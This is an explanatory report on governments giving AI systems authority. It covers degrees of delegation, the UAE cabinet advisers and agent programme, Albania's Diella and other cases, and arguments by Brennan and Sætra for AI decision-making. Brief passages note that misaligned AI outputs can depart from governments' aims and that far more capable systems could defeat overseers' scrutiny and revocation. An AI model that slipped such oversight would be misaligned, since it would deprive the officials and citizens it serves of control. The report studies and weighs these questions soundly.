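# Giving AI Systems Governmental Authority: Whether It Can Work, Why Governments Do It, and When It Would Improve Decisions

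## What it means to give an AI system governmental authority

Governmental authority is the power to make decisions that bind other people in the name of the state, such as granting a licence, setting a tax or closing a border. A government gives some of that authority to an AI system when it assigns the system a formal role in those decisions. The role may be small, as when a ministry asks a language model, a program that learned from large amounts of text to write and answer questions, to summarise the evidence on a bill. It may also be large, as when software fines a driver without an official seeing the case first. The United Arab Emirates has given an AI system an advisory seat in its cabinet, and Albania has named one its minister for public procurement.

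### Five degrees of authority

How much authority a government gives an AI system depends on what has to happen before the system's output affects people. The table shows five degrees of authority for each of two decisions, awarding a contract to build a road and closing a region's schools in an epidemic.

| What the system does | Road contract | School closures |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | It checks the bids for missing papers and compares their prices with past contracts. Officials choose the winner. | It forecasts infections with schools open and with schools shut. The minister works out what to do. |
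| Recommends | It ranks the bidders and names a winner. An official signs or refuses. | It advises closing secondary schools for three weeks. Nothing happens until the minister gives the order. |
| Decides unless an official objects | It names the winner, and the award takes effect after ten days unless an official blocks it. | It issues an order on Friday for Monday morning. The minister has the weekend to stop it. |
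| Decides subject to appeal | It awards the contract at once. A losing bidder can go to a review board. | It closes the schools at once. A parent can ask a court to lift the order. |
| Decides finally | Its award stands, and no board or court can change it. | The schools stay shut until the system reopens them. |

A system has advisory authority when it informs or recommends but a human still decides. It makes a default decision when its output takes effect unless an official objects. It has decision authority when its output is the binding decision, even if someone can appeal it later.

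Moving from a recommendation to a default decision changes what happens when nobody acts. If an overworked procurement officer never opens the file, a recommendation stalls but a default decision takes effect. The value of an appeal also depends on whether it is heard in time. A review board can cancel a road contract before digging starts, but a court that hears parents' objections to a school closure after a month will be ruling on a closure that has already ended. In a fast epidemic, a decision may therefore be final in practice even if it can be appealed.

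Engineers have ranked machines in similar ways for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the history from the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work through the levels now familiar from self-driving cars. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues proposed five levels for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks over many steps. The levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches a risky step, and an observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. One limitation for government use is that the scale covers only the user and the machine. It leaves out the people a government decision affects and their rights, such as a losing bidder's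 right to challenge a contract award.

Another common set of terms comes from the debate about military drones. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon fires only on command, "on the loop" if it fires by itself but a human can override it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can override it. The legal philosopher John Danaher applied these terms to tax enforcement in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government organised around algorithms. In his on-the-loop example, a system sifts financial data and automatically issues recommendations, warrants or court summonses, and officials then choose whether to follow them. That system is only making recommendations, because nothing happens until an official acts, whereas an on-the-loop drone makes the decision unless someone stops it. Because "on the loop" covers both cases, the term doesn't reliably show who is deciding.

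Authority also differs from autonomy. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, defines authority as which decisions a system may make and autonomy as how independently it carries them out. An agent that spends a week by itself gathering data on school closures and then writes a memo has plenty of autonomy but no authority to close a school. A fixed formula for late-filing penalties has almost no autonomy, but it does have authority, because its output determines the penalty.

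An AI system's authority in practice may differ from its authority on paper. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. A system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while a manager keeps formal authority. Suppose the epidemic system offers the minister three closure plans but leaves out smaller classes, which would have worked as well. The minister may never think of them.

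Courts have still relied on the line between advice and decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, in sentencing. The court required a warning about the program's opacity and limits, and said the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this line can hold while the gap in ability between judge and program is modest, because the judge can still form an independent view. If the gap were much wider, the judge might not be able to.

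### Single cases, general rules and national strategy

The kind of decision matters as much as the degree of authority. Some decisions settle a single case, such as awarding one road contract or closing one school after an outbreak. Others make a general rule, such as writing the formula that scores all bids or setting the infection rate at which any school must close. Others determine national strategy, such as choosing between roads and railways for the next thirty years, or between eliminating a disease and slowing its spread.

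Decisions about single cases are usually the easiest to hand over to an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) cites an estimate that Britain's public services handle about a billion small transactions a year. Many of these, such as passport renewals and tax returns, follow standard rules. The volume also makes the system easier to check, since after ten thousand benefit claims an auditor can compare its error rate with that of the clerks. A one-off mistake affects one claimant, who can complain. Large road contracts are also single cases, but they are harder to check because a ministry awards few of them and potholes take years to appear.

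Whoever writes a general rule has to decide what it should achieve, and they cannot work that out from past cases. A formula for scoring bids, for example, has to set how much weight a lower price gets against a quieter building site or work for local firms. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that there is no established science for choosing which goal a government should optimise for, and they call any single goal a gross oversimplification. A legislature can still choose the goals and weights itself and have an AI system find the rule that serves them best. But an error in a rule matters more than an error in a single decision, because it is repeated in every case.

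National strategy is the hardest case. Such decisions are rare, and their results take decades to show and are hard to separate from the effects of other events, so a system has little chance to build up a record. In *Could robots do better than our current leaders?* (2018), the public policy scholar Zeger van der Wal saw obvious attractions in robot leaders but doubted that AI would be much use where information is imperfect, contested, morally ambiguous or partly hidden. He observed that major policy and diplomacy consist of exactly such situations. Language models can now read a diplomatic cable and argue about it, so his doubt about messy information is weaker than it was. His other doubts remain stronger, because a model that reads better still cannot see a fact that the other side has kept out of every document, or find an agreement about aims that does not exist.

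Before AI was considered for this role, economists asked which tasks elected politicians should leave to unelected officials. *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008) favors politicians where society's preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, or where losers need compensation. It favors bureaucrats where short-term temptation is strong or vested interests have a lot at stake. By these criteria, the road contract is a good candidate for delegation because construction firms have a strong incentive to pressure a minister. School closures are a poor candidate because parents, teachers and employers lose different things, and somebody has to decide who gets help. Alesina and Tabellini also found that politicians generally depart from these criteria when they choose what to delegate.

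### Delegating to an agent that knows more

Governments have long given power to people and institutions that understand a subject better than they do. Political scientists call this delegation, and analyse it as a relation between a principal, who holds a power, and an agent, who exercises it on the principal's behalf. The agent may be a person, an institution or software. Problems arise because the agent knows more than the principal and may also have different goals.

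Central banks are the best-known case. Legislators could set interest rates themselves, but Bernanke (2010), in *Central Bank Independence, Transparency, and Accountability*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Federal Reserve, explained why they would be tempted to set them too low before an election. Low rates raise output and employment for a while, but then those gains disappear and the inflation remains. Households and firms that expect this ask for higher wages and prices in advance, so inflation can rise even without the boom. An independent bank can promise low inflation and be believed. Bernanke was defending his own institution, but he cited studies in which more independent central banks achieved better inflation results without slower growth. He also recalled that when the British government announced independence for the Bank of England on 6 May 1997, yields on long-term government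 bonds fell sharply, probably because investors now expected less inflation.

This independence covers only the choice of means. Congress sets the goals of American monetary policy and the Federal Reserve chooses how to pursue them, which a speech from the Boston Fed calls the "what" and the "how". A mandate is the stated scope, aims and limits of a delegated power. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, would grant such mandates only under demanding conditions, which *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of his book in The American Interest, sets out. The goal must be clear, with steady support across parties, and outsiders must be able to monitor it. Politicians must have trouble keeping to the goal themselves. The agency needs tools that everyone expects to work, and its job should not involve large choices about who gains and who loses.

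Regulatory agencies often have looser mandates. They write rules, investigate, and judge individual cases. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, treats them as a precedent for handing the regulation of AI to AI systems. Agencies know more than the legislature that created them and the courts that review them. They can also drift from their purpose, either through internal pressures or through capture, when the industry comes to steer its regulator. Under American law, Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and has to be explicit if it wants the agency to settle a question of major importance. After the agency acts, a court that cannot tell whether a technical decision was right can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons.

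A principal also needs a way to remove an agent or take back its powers, and American law on removal changed in 2026. On 29 June the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss at will the members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), members of dozens of similar agencies have probably lost their protection from such dismissal too. The same day, the Court kept a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, in her post while her case continues. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the grounds for that decision as narrow. Congress can still take back the powers it gave the agencies, but a president who now controls those powers might well veto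 the bill.

An AI system fits this picture with some changes. It has no career to protect or party to please, but Wuttke and colleagues point out that its outputs can depart from what the government wants because of skewed training data or a badly specified objective. Misalignment is a difference between the aims a system pursues and the aims of those it should serve. Wuttke and colleagues expect three problems: officials struggle to assess how the system reaches its decisions, they grow dependent on it as their own expertise fades, and citizens lack a clear way to contest the result. In textbook theory, the principal also writes the contract, but a ministry that buys AI may have to accept the vendor's terms.

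Rost argues that oversight of central banks works because the gap in expertise is limited. Legislators with a few staff economists can see whether inflation hit its target, question the governor and eventually replace the governor. Overseers can't replace an AI system in the way they replace a person, and a system far more capable than they are would undermine both their questioning and their measurements. Revocability, the practical ability to take back a delegated power, therefore requires people who can tell when to take it back and people who can do the work afterwards, as well as a clause in a statute.

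### Good decisions and the right to make them

Decision quality means how well decisions serve the aims set for them, given both the results and what the decider could have known at the time. The latter matters because results depend partly on luck. A minister who closes schools based on a sound forecast has not decided badly if the virus then fades for reasons nobody foresaw. The human baseline for comparison is the actual performance of the officials whose decisions the system would replace, including the effects of fatigue and occasional bribery.

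Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for others, which is different from the ability to make good ones. A stranger who walks into the ministry and awards the road contract to the best firm has made a good decision without the right to make it. An elected minister's order to close the schools can still be binding even if all the evidence is against it. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone should be in charge because they know better. Central bankers face a version of this problem because voters cannot remove them, and Tucker warns in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that courts cannot make up for that.

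Instrumentalism is the view that political authority is justified by the quality of its results. Proceduralism is the view that its justification depends at least partly on how decisions are made and who makes them. Danaher rejects the pure form of each and gives weight to both outcomes and procedure. Pure instrumentalism would allow cruelty to witnesses whenever it made a verdict more accurate, and pure proceduralism would accept plainly bad decisions if the process was respectful. For AI, the dispute becomes practical when a system makes a correct decision but cannot explain it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a decision without comprehensible reasons looks arbitrary to the people subject to it, even if it is correct.

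In these terms, the central claim is that authority should pass to an AI system only if decisions improve. This raises the questions of whether improvement is necessary and whether it is sufficient. A finance ministry might be content with decisions that are just as good and cost half as much. Proceduralists will say improvement is not sufficient, and so will anyone who fears that a state could lose the ability to govern itself through a series of handovers that each looked sensible. Instrumentalists can most easily accept improvement as sufficient, but as Rost notes, even they need an independent standard for results and a way to tell when an institution falls below it.

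### From philosopher-kings to AI agents

The idea is much older than computers. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, Jeremy Bentham hoped to settle policy by adding up pleasures and pains, and socialist planners proposed to direct whole economies from the centre. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) identifies a premise common to all three schemes, that whoever sees more governs better, and treats arguments for AI rule as a revival of it. Friedrich Hayek objected that central planners could not gather the knowledge they would need, and the political scientist Robert Dahl that no identifiable group of people had ever shown the knowledge and virtue that ruling demands. Computers seemed to offer planners the knowledge they lacked. In the early 1970s Salvador Allende's government in Chile and the British consultant Stafford Beer built Cybersyn, a telex network that carried production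 figures from nationalised factories to a computer in Santiago until the coup of 1973 ended the project.

Later systems entered government through administrative work. In 2006 the sociologist A. Aneesh used "algocracy" for organisations in which algorithms shape what people can do, as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy. Danaher brought the word into political philosophy ten years later as a neutral term. He wrote about software that collects and sorts the data officials use to make decisions, and explicitly excluded machines that seize power. He thought such software threatened legitimacy by leaving officials less room for judgement. Much of it searched large datasets for patterns, for instance to identify likely tax evaders. Caputo observes that governing consists largely of research, analysis and drafting. Language models can do this work, and agents can also file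 the form or issue the decision. A ministry that once commissioned a separate program for each task can now try the same general system on a benefit claim and a cabinet paper.

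## What governments have handed over so far

The United Arab Emirates and Albania have announced the largest transfers of authority to AI systems, but neither has yet shown one of these systems making a binding decision on a contract, licence or benefit. Most systems in use today advise ministers or help staff. The table compares the authority that governments and politicians announced with what each system was doing by early December 2026. It leaves out older automation such as speed cameras, which have triggered fines under fixed rules for decades.

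| System | Authority announced | What it does so far |
|---|---|---|
| UAE: AI advisers to the Cabinet | Recommends | Recommends, since the Cabinet approved the rollout in September 2026 |
| UAE: agents for half of the federal government | Decides and acts without an official | Four agents help with purchasing, tax audits, customer service and IT. Most other projects are still in preparation. |
| Albania: Diella, "minister" for procurement | Decides who wins public tenders | Helps people use an online services portal. Officials still award tenders. |
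| Kazakhstan: SKAI, a member of a state fund's board | Votes alongside human directors | Holds one vote among several |
| Brazil: a city ordinance in Porto Alegre | None announced in advance | Drafted a text that the city council passed |
| AI "candidates" in Japan, Britain and the United States | Guides or makes an elected person's decisions | Nothing, because none of them won |

### AI advisers in the UAE Cabinet

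On 20 June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the UAE and ruler of Dubai, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. It would also join the ministerial council that vets proposals for the Cabinet, and the board of every federal body and government company, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). It was meant to support decisions, analyse them immediately and give technical advice. Formally, the system can only make recommendations, but they can cover an unusually wide range of subjects.

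In September 2026, the Cabinet approved the rollout of a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialised advisers. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the advisers estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each policy, law or project that comes before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make a recommendation. They also follow up on whether ministries carry out the Cabinet's decisions. That account does not link the advisers to the National AI System, so it is unclear which AI system, if any, advised the Cabinet between January and September.

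The advisers draw on an approved list of inputs and sources. This should keep out unreliable material, but it also gives some of the real authority to the officials who maintain the list. If the list contains ten studies of motorways and none of railways, ministers will probably get a well-argued recommendation for a motorway.

At the same meeting, the Cabinet also approved a system for issuing Cabinet decisions quickly and without interruption, with support from "agentic AI", the government's term for AI agents. The official account describes it in one sentence. The system might only draft and circulate decisions that ministers have already made, which would leave authority with them. Or it might clear routine business between meetings, which could amount to a default decision or more.

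The government also wants AI to help write laws. In April 2025 Sheikh Mohammed said an AI-powered legislative system would make lawmaking faster and more precise, the Dubai Media Office reported. In January 2026 the government was still developing what it calls a Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem for this purpose. UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) describes it as operating under full human oversight.

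### Half of the federal government on AI agents by 2028

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced that half of the UAE federal government's sectors, services and operations would run on AI agents within two years. He wrote in a post that AI "analyses, decides, executes, and improves in real time" (Khaleej Times, *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI*, 2026). Three months earlier Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, had said in Davos that AI may inform decisions but "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human".

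The two statements are hard to reconcile. If authority means setting the mandate and answering for the results, ministers can keep it while agents decide thousands of cases. But if it means making the binding decision, either the agents do not really decide or authority does not remain human. Official statements since then have described both independent AI decisions and human leadership. In May, Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) described the aim as models capable of "making decisions independently". In August the government extended the project to strategy, foresight and policy, and *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) gives the slogan for that work as "Human leads, AI enables".

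Whether an agent has governmental authority also depends on whom it works for. An agent that approves a licence application for the state has that authority, but one that fills in the application for a resident does not. A public explanation by the UAE Government (2026) mixes the two, describing both assistants that complete permitted steps for users and systems that "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks". Mira, an assistant that will let people request any federal service by typing or speaking, appears to work for the user. Its rollout begins in March 2027, and the government wants every service on it by the end of that year. If a service counts as converted once Mira can handle the request, the government could reach its 50% target without any official giving up a decision.

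The first phase covers services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* lists these four groups but no individual services. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an agent will grant residence permits or only answer questions about them.

More is known about the first four agents, which the government launched on 20 May at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and senior officials, Dubai Media Office reported. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Rolls Out 4 AI Agents to Speed Procurement, Audits, and Support*, one speeds up government purchasing, one improves tax compliance checks and shortens audits, one helps service staff respond faster, and one manages IT problems. These descriptions suggest that the agents supply information or assist officials,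 but the tax agent could have more authority. If it picks which companies to audit, its choice burdens those companies even if an official signs the final assessment.

Most of the work since then has been preparation. In June the government gave 50 federal bodies 90 days each to launch a service that uses agents. But Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* lists the three stages as choosing a service, designing it and planning its implementation, so the 90 days end with a plan. Many of the priority areas are internal, such as human resources, maintenance and facilities management, but the list also includes procurement, internal audit and legislative affairs. On 9 September a ministerial council reviewed the results of the first phase, which consisted of building skills, surveying services and setting priorities. The ministries' own projects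 would launch in the next phase, according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026).

In late November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the whole programme and a shared platform, FedAI, where federal bodies can build and run agents. Seventeen technology partners joined it, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, according to *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also describes an "Agent Control Tower" for the agents, which AI systems and human reviewers will audit continuously. If it works as described, it could catch an agent that has started making bad decisions. But auditing decisions afterwards is a weaker safeguard than requiring an official's approval first, and it is unclear from the description which agents will need approval.

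### Speed targets and the first results

Ministers have a personal reason to move fast. When Sheikh Mohammed announced the plan in April, he said that ministers, directors general and federal bodies would be assessed on their ability to adopt the change, their speed in applying the new standards, and their understanding and mastery of the technology. The list of criteria in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* does not include better decisions, although the plan ties the wider rollout to assessments of performance and impact.

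Each federal body also sets its own targets and indicators, so a minister has good reason to convert the easiest services first and to choose indicators that will look good by 2028. The ministerial council that vets policy for the Cabinet might correct for this, but it also has the job of spreading AI through the government. It was renamed the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development after the April plan, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*.

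The November strategy does include a target for quality. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the government wants to cut the time it takes to complete operations and develop strategies by at least half, and to improve the quality and accuracy of its outputs by 90%. The 90% is hard to interpret without a starting point. An office that gets 80 files in 100 right cannot become 90% more accurate, because it would then get 152 files in 100 right. The government may mean 90% fewer errors, which would take that office from 20 mistakes to two. To check that, someone would have to count the mistakes officials make now.

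Few results have come out so far. The UAE Ministry of Finance, which has put generative AI into its call centre, reported that in the first half of 2026 the centre resolved 97.11% of enquiries at first contact and customer happiness reached 95.43%, both against targets of 90%. These figures are good for a call centre, but they don't show whether callers got correct answers, and comparing them with targets doesn't show how much of the performance came from AI. The call centre also only provides information, so its results are little help in judging AI agents that would decide cases.

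### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. He said that decisions on tenders would move step by step from the ministries to Diella, and that tenders would become 100% free of corruption. Diella was already in use as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services.

Corruption, the problem Rama wanted to solve, is serious in Albania. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites data showing that prosecutors have brought corruption-related cases against 30 former senior officials, and that ten officials have been convicted. Transparency International ranks the country 91st out of 182 in its index of perceived corruption.

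The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional. Albania's constitution opens ministerial posts to anyone who could be elected to parliament, which means adult citizens. The president's decree on the new government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, which can be read as leaving the ministerial power with him and giving Diella only the title.

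Diella may not be the program that handles tenders. Brojka understood from public information and enquiries that AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, would buy a different system for that purpose, and considered Rama's announcement close to public relations. Parliament created the legal basis before Diella, in 2024, when it amended the procurement law so that AI could help draft calls for tenders, support electronic auctions and monitor contracts. AI could also automate part of the complaints procedure by freezing or unfreezing a tender depending on the response to a complaint. If no official has to confirm the freeze, software would be making a real, though small, decision that binds every firm in the tender.

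Describing the planned system at an event on procurement, Rama said that the government was putting the entire process "into the hands of artificial intelligence", with humans absent from most of it. But he also said that committees would always make the final decision, as Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement* reported. On 17 November 2026, 14 months after Diella's appointment, he presented the new procurement model and repeated that humans would make the decisions. He also said that the government was ready to start building the system, according to the government's account of the event, Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

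Reported dates for the timetable also conflict. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target of autumn 2027 for bringing AI into procurement, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), from October, gives the start of its use as "within autumn". The 2027 date is much more plausible, because the government wasn't ready to start building until mid-November.

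Under the plans, Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. It would also oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. A second assistant, Gjoni, will join it, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

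The committee that signs the award has to work with these earlier choices. Officials can favour a firm through the specification, for example by requiring a feature that only one supplier's product has. The committee can then follow every rule and still give the contract to the intended winner. Automating the specification could remove that opportunity or pass it to whoever configures the software.

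The agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group, according to a report by the investigative journalism network OCCRP (carried by 24 Orë, 2026). *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle money. An investigation does not prove guilt, but it weakens the argument that software takes corruptible people out of procurement. Brojka argues that a model trained on past tenders with hidden corruption would go on favouring the same bidders, and finds the government's anti-corruption claim unsubstantiated.

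Rama's figures could provide part of a human baseline. In his November speech he said that procedures without open competition had fallen from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and that 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 had only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These improvements came before the new system existed, so the government would have to show a change beyond the existing trend before crediting AI. Counting bids would not be enough, because firms can agree to submit losing bids that make a rigged tender look competitive.

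### A board vote, an ordinance and some candidates

Kazakhstan has gone beyond using AI for advice in one institution. In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that holds stakes in the national railway and the main oil and uranium companies, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. A board vote is hard to place among the five degrees of authority because its influence varies. SKAI's vote would usually change nothing, but it would decide the matter if the human directors split evenly, and it could carry more weight if they get used to following it. The fund manages public wealth and doesn't issue orders to citizens, so this is a vote over state companies more than a power to govern.

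In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance that would stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged, without telling his colleagues where it came from. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed its origin only after it had become law. ChatGPT had added provisions he hadn't asked for, including a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter. The councillors kept all their formal authority, but they approved a general rule without knowing that some of its provisions came from ChatGPT alone. Officials in the United States have since begun using AI to draft federal regulations.

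Candidates who offered voters an AI system have done badly. Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in 2018, promising policy by AI, and came third with about 4,000 votes. In 2024 Steve Endacott stood for the British parliament as "AI Steve" and won 179 votes. The same year Victor Miller promised to run Cheyenne, Wyoming, by following a chatbot called VIC, and lost the mayoral primary with 327 votes. In each race the legal candidate was the person, not the AI system. If Miller had won, VIC would have had only advisory authority, and he could have broken his promise to follow it at any time.

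### What nobody has measured

The governments have been much more specific about titles and deadlines than about mandates. The UAE has announced how many advisers serve its Cabinet and by when half of its operations should run on agents. It has not made clear which decisions an agent may make alone, whether speed or accuracy takes priority when they conflict, or what error rate would lead a ministry to withdraw an agent. Albania has promised that committees will decide, but it has not said how much of a tender they may reopen once the system has evaluated the bids.

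None of these governments has published figures that would show whether decisions have improved. To judge the Cabinet advisers, the public would need to know how often ministers follow a recommendation, and how those decisions turn out compared with the ones where ministers don't. For an agent that handles permits or tax audits, it would help to know how its error rate compares with the staff's on the same cases, and how many people successfully appeal. For Albania's tenders, the public would need to know the price paid, the quality of what the state received, and any signs of collusion. For SKAI, a first step would be a record of the votes in which it disagreed with the human directors.

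Some of this evidence has to be collected before the handover. A ministry that wants to compare an agent with its staff needs a record of how the staff handled the same kinds of cases, including their mistakes. If it converts the service and reassigns the staff first, it may never be able to make a fair comparison.

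## The case for giving AI systems authority where they decide better

The instrumentalist case for AI authority is that a government wrongs its citizens if it keeps a decision with officials when an AI system would reliably make it better. Flood evacuations are a useful example. A river is rising above a town, and by midnight someone has to decide whether to order 3,000 people out of their homes. Suppose an AI system that reads every gauge upstream makes the right call more often than the duty officer. The argument for letting the system give the order has four steps:

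1. Governments impose decisions by force, and those decisions can cost people their homes, their liberty or their lives.
2. People therefore have a right to competent decisions from whoever governs them.
3. In some fields an AI system reliably makes better decisions than officials do, or will before long.
4. So a government that keeps those decisions with its officials withholds something its people have a right to.

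### A right to competent government

The best-known defence of a right to competent decisions comes from the philosopher Jason Brennan, who was writing about voters. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he imagines three juries. One ignores the evidence, one follows a conspiracy theory, and one convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. He argues that in each case the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict and the state has no right to enforce it, even if the defendant is guilty.

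Brennan generalises this into a "competence principle", which holds that it is unjust for a state to take people's lives, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision made incompetently or by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. The principle covers officials as well as jurors, since citizens can't opt out of either's decisions. Citizens, he writes, "may demand competence from government officials and decision-makers as a matter of right". He mentions central banks, whose mistakes can help turn a recession into a depression.

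He then applies the principle to elections and concludes that only citizens with enough political competence should vote. This is a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He calls it less unjust than universal suffrage, without claiming that it is fully just. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *For Epistocracy* (2018), he also questions whether people have a right to take part in democratic decisions at all, because a vote gives a person a small amount of power over everyone else, whereas choosing a religion or a partner mainly concerns one's own life.

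Brennan wrote on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians that Plato's philosopher-kings would govern better than a democracy, but that none are available. AI could remove that obstacle. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI, although it raises a new one. For example, critics worry that the voters who pass a competence exam would come mostly from one class or race and share its hidden biases. Software doesn't belong to a class, but it can still pick up biases from its data and its makers.

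The competence principle alone doesn't justify AI rule, though, because it only sets a minimum. A duty officer who studies the gauges and thinks carefully meets it, even if a machine would have done better. Her town has a complaint under the principle only if she falls short, for instance by never looking at the gauges. Brennan also describes the principle as at best a necessary condition for holding power, which is how he avoids inferring that experts should be bosses. It could disqualify a careless officer without giving an AI system the right to replace her.

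It also applies to each decision separately. If a jury handled all its other cases well but ignored the evidence in yours, Brennan thinks you can reject its verdict. By the same reasoning, an AI system's good average record would be a poor answer to someone whose case it had botched. But his underlying concern is risk. He compares a bad jury to a doctor who lets a witchdoctor pick a drug by reading alphabet soup, which would be wrong even if the drug worked. If tests show that a system exposes people to less risk than officials do, that concern favours the system.

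### A duty to consult better judges

The duties of officials can explain why a government should prefer a better decision to a good one. Anyone who takes public office commits to deciding as well as they can with the resources they have. If this duty covers methods as well as effort, an official who knowingly keeps using a worse method breaks it, however hard they work. So if engineers build an AI system that is ethically robust and provably better at political judgements, governments would be morally obliged to consult it unless they had an overriding reason not to. Until then, they are free to experiment with AI advice but have no duty to seek it.

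This argument rests largely on human error. The Gates Foundation spent about $1.7 billion on creating small schools after a study of 1,662 Pennsylvania schools found that the best were usually small. The worst also tended to be small, because average results vary more when there are fewer pupils. In a study of Israeli parole hearings, judges granted about 65% of requests just after a meal break and steadily fewer as the next break approached. Critics later pointed out that the cases were not heard in random order, so hunger may explain less of this pattern than it first seemed.

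Statistical methods have long matched or beaten experts at many kinds of prediction, but that record doesn't cover everything governments do. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, agreed that people do worse than algorithms where the clues are weak but real. They put long-term political forecasts in a different category, where outcomes are unpredictable. Algorithms have no advantage when there are no clues to find. The evidence supports consulting AI about floods or tax fraud more strongly than about a thirty-year foreign policy, unless newer systems can find clues that people have missed.

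Even at its strongest, the argument supports only advisory authority. Officials can meet the duty by taking a system's suggestions seriously and using them to check their own views. That might have been enough in the small-schools case, since an adviser only had to check how many small schools were at the bottom of the rankings. To justify a duty to obey the system rather than just consult it, a defender has to show that officials who hear its advice still make worse decisions than it would make alone. This could be true if officials ignore good advice to please a donor or have no time to consider it.

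### Sætra's magical decision box

Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, goes further and defends letting AI make policy. He asks readers to imagine a society that has discovered a "magical decision box". People give it goals, constraints and information, and it produces policies. Nobody can work out how it reasons, but in rigorous tests it has significantly outperformed human experts at achieving the goals, and nobody has found a major error. Sætra uses the box to set aside the question of whether AI can do this. He did not think the AI of 2020 could, and wrote that his paper was "null and void" unless that changed.

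His argument rests on three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and that the primary purpose of politics is to find those values. The second is that a society should carry out the policies that best serve them. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering, and complex social and economic questions. He calls the defence shallow because it does not answer the objections to these premises, and he then considers five objections.

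One objection comes from Aristotle's idea that people are political animals, who need to participate fully in politics to be satisfied. Sætra replies that few people take much part now, and that Aristotle sometimes ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's. A related objection is that people won't consider a government legitimate if they have no part in it. He answers that they would still debate the society's values, which are easier to understand than the details of policy. He also cites WeBuildAI, a project in which ordinary participants helped design the algorithm for a food donation service. The project made the service more efficient, and people considered it fairer.

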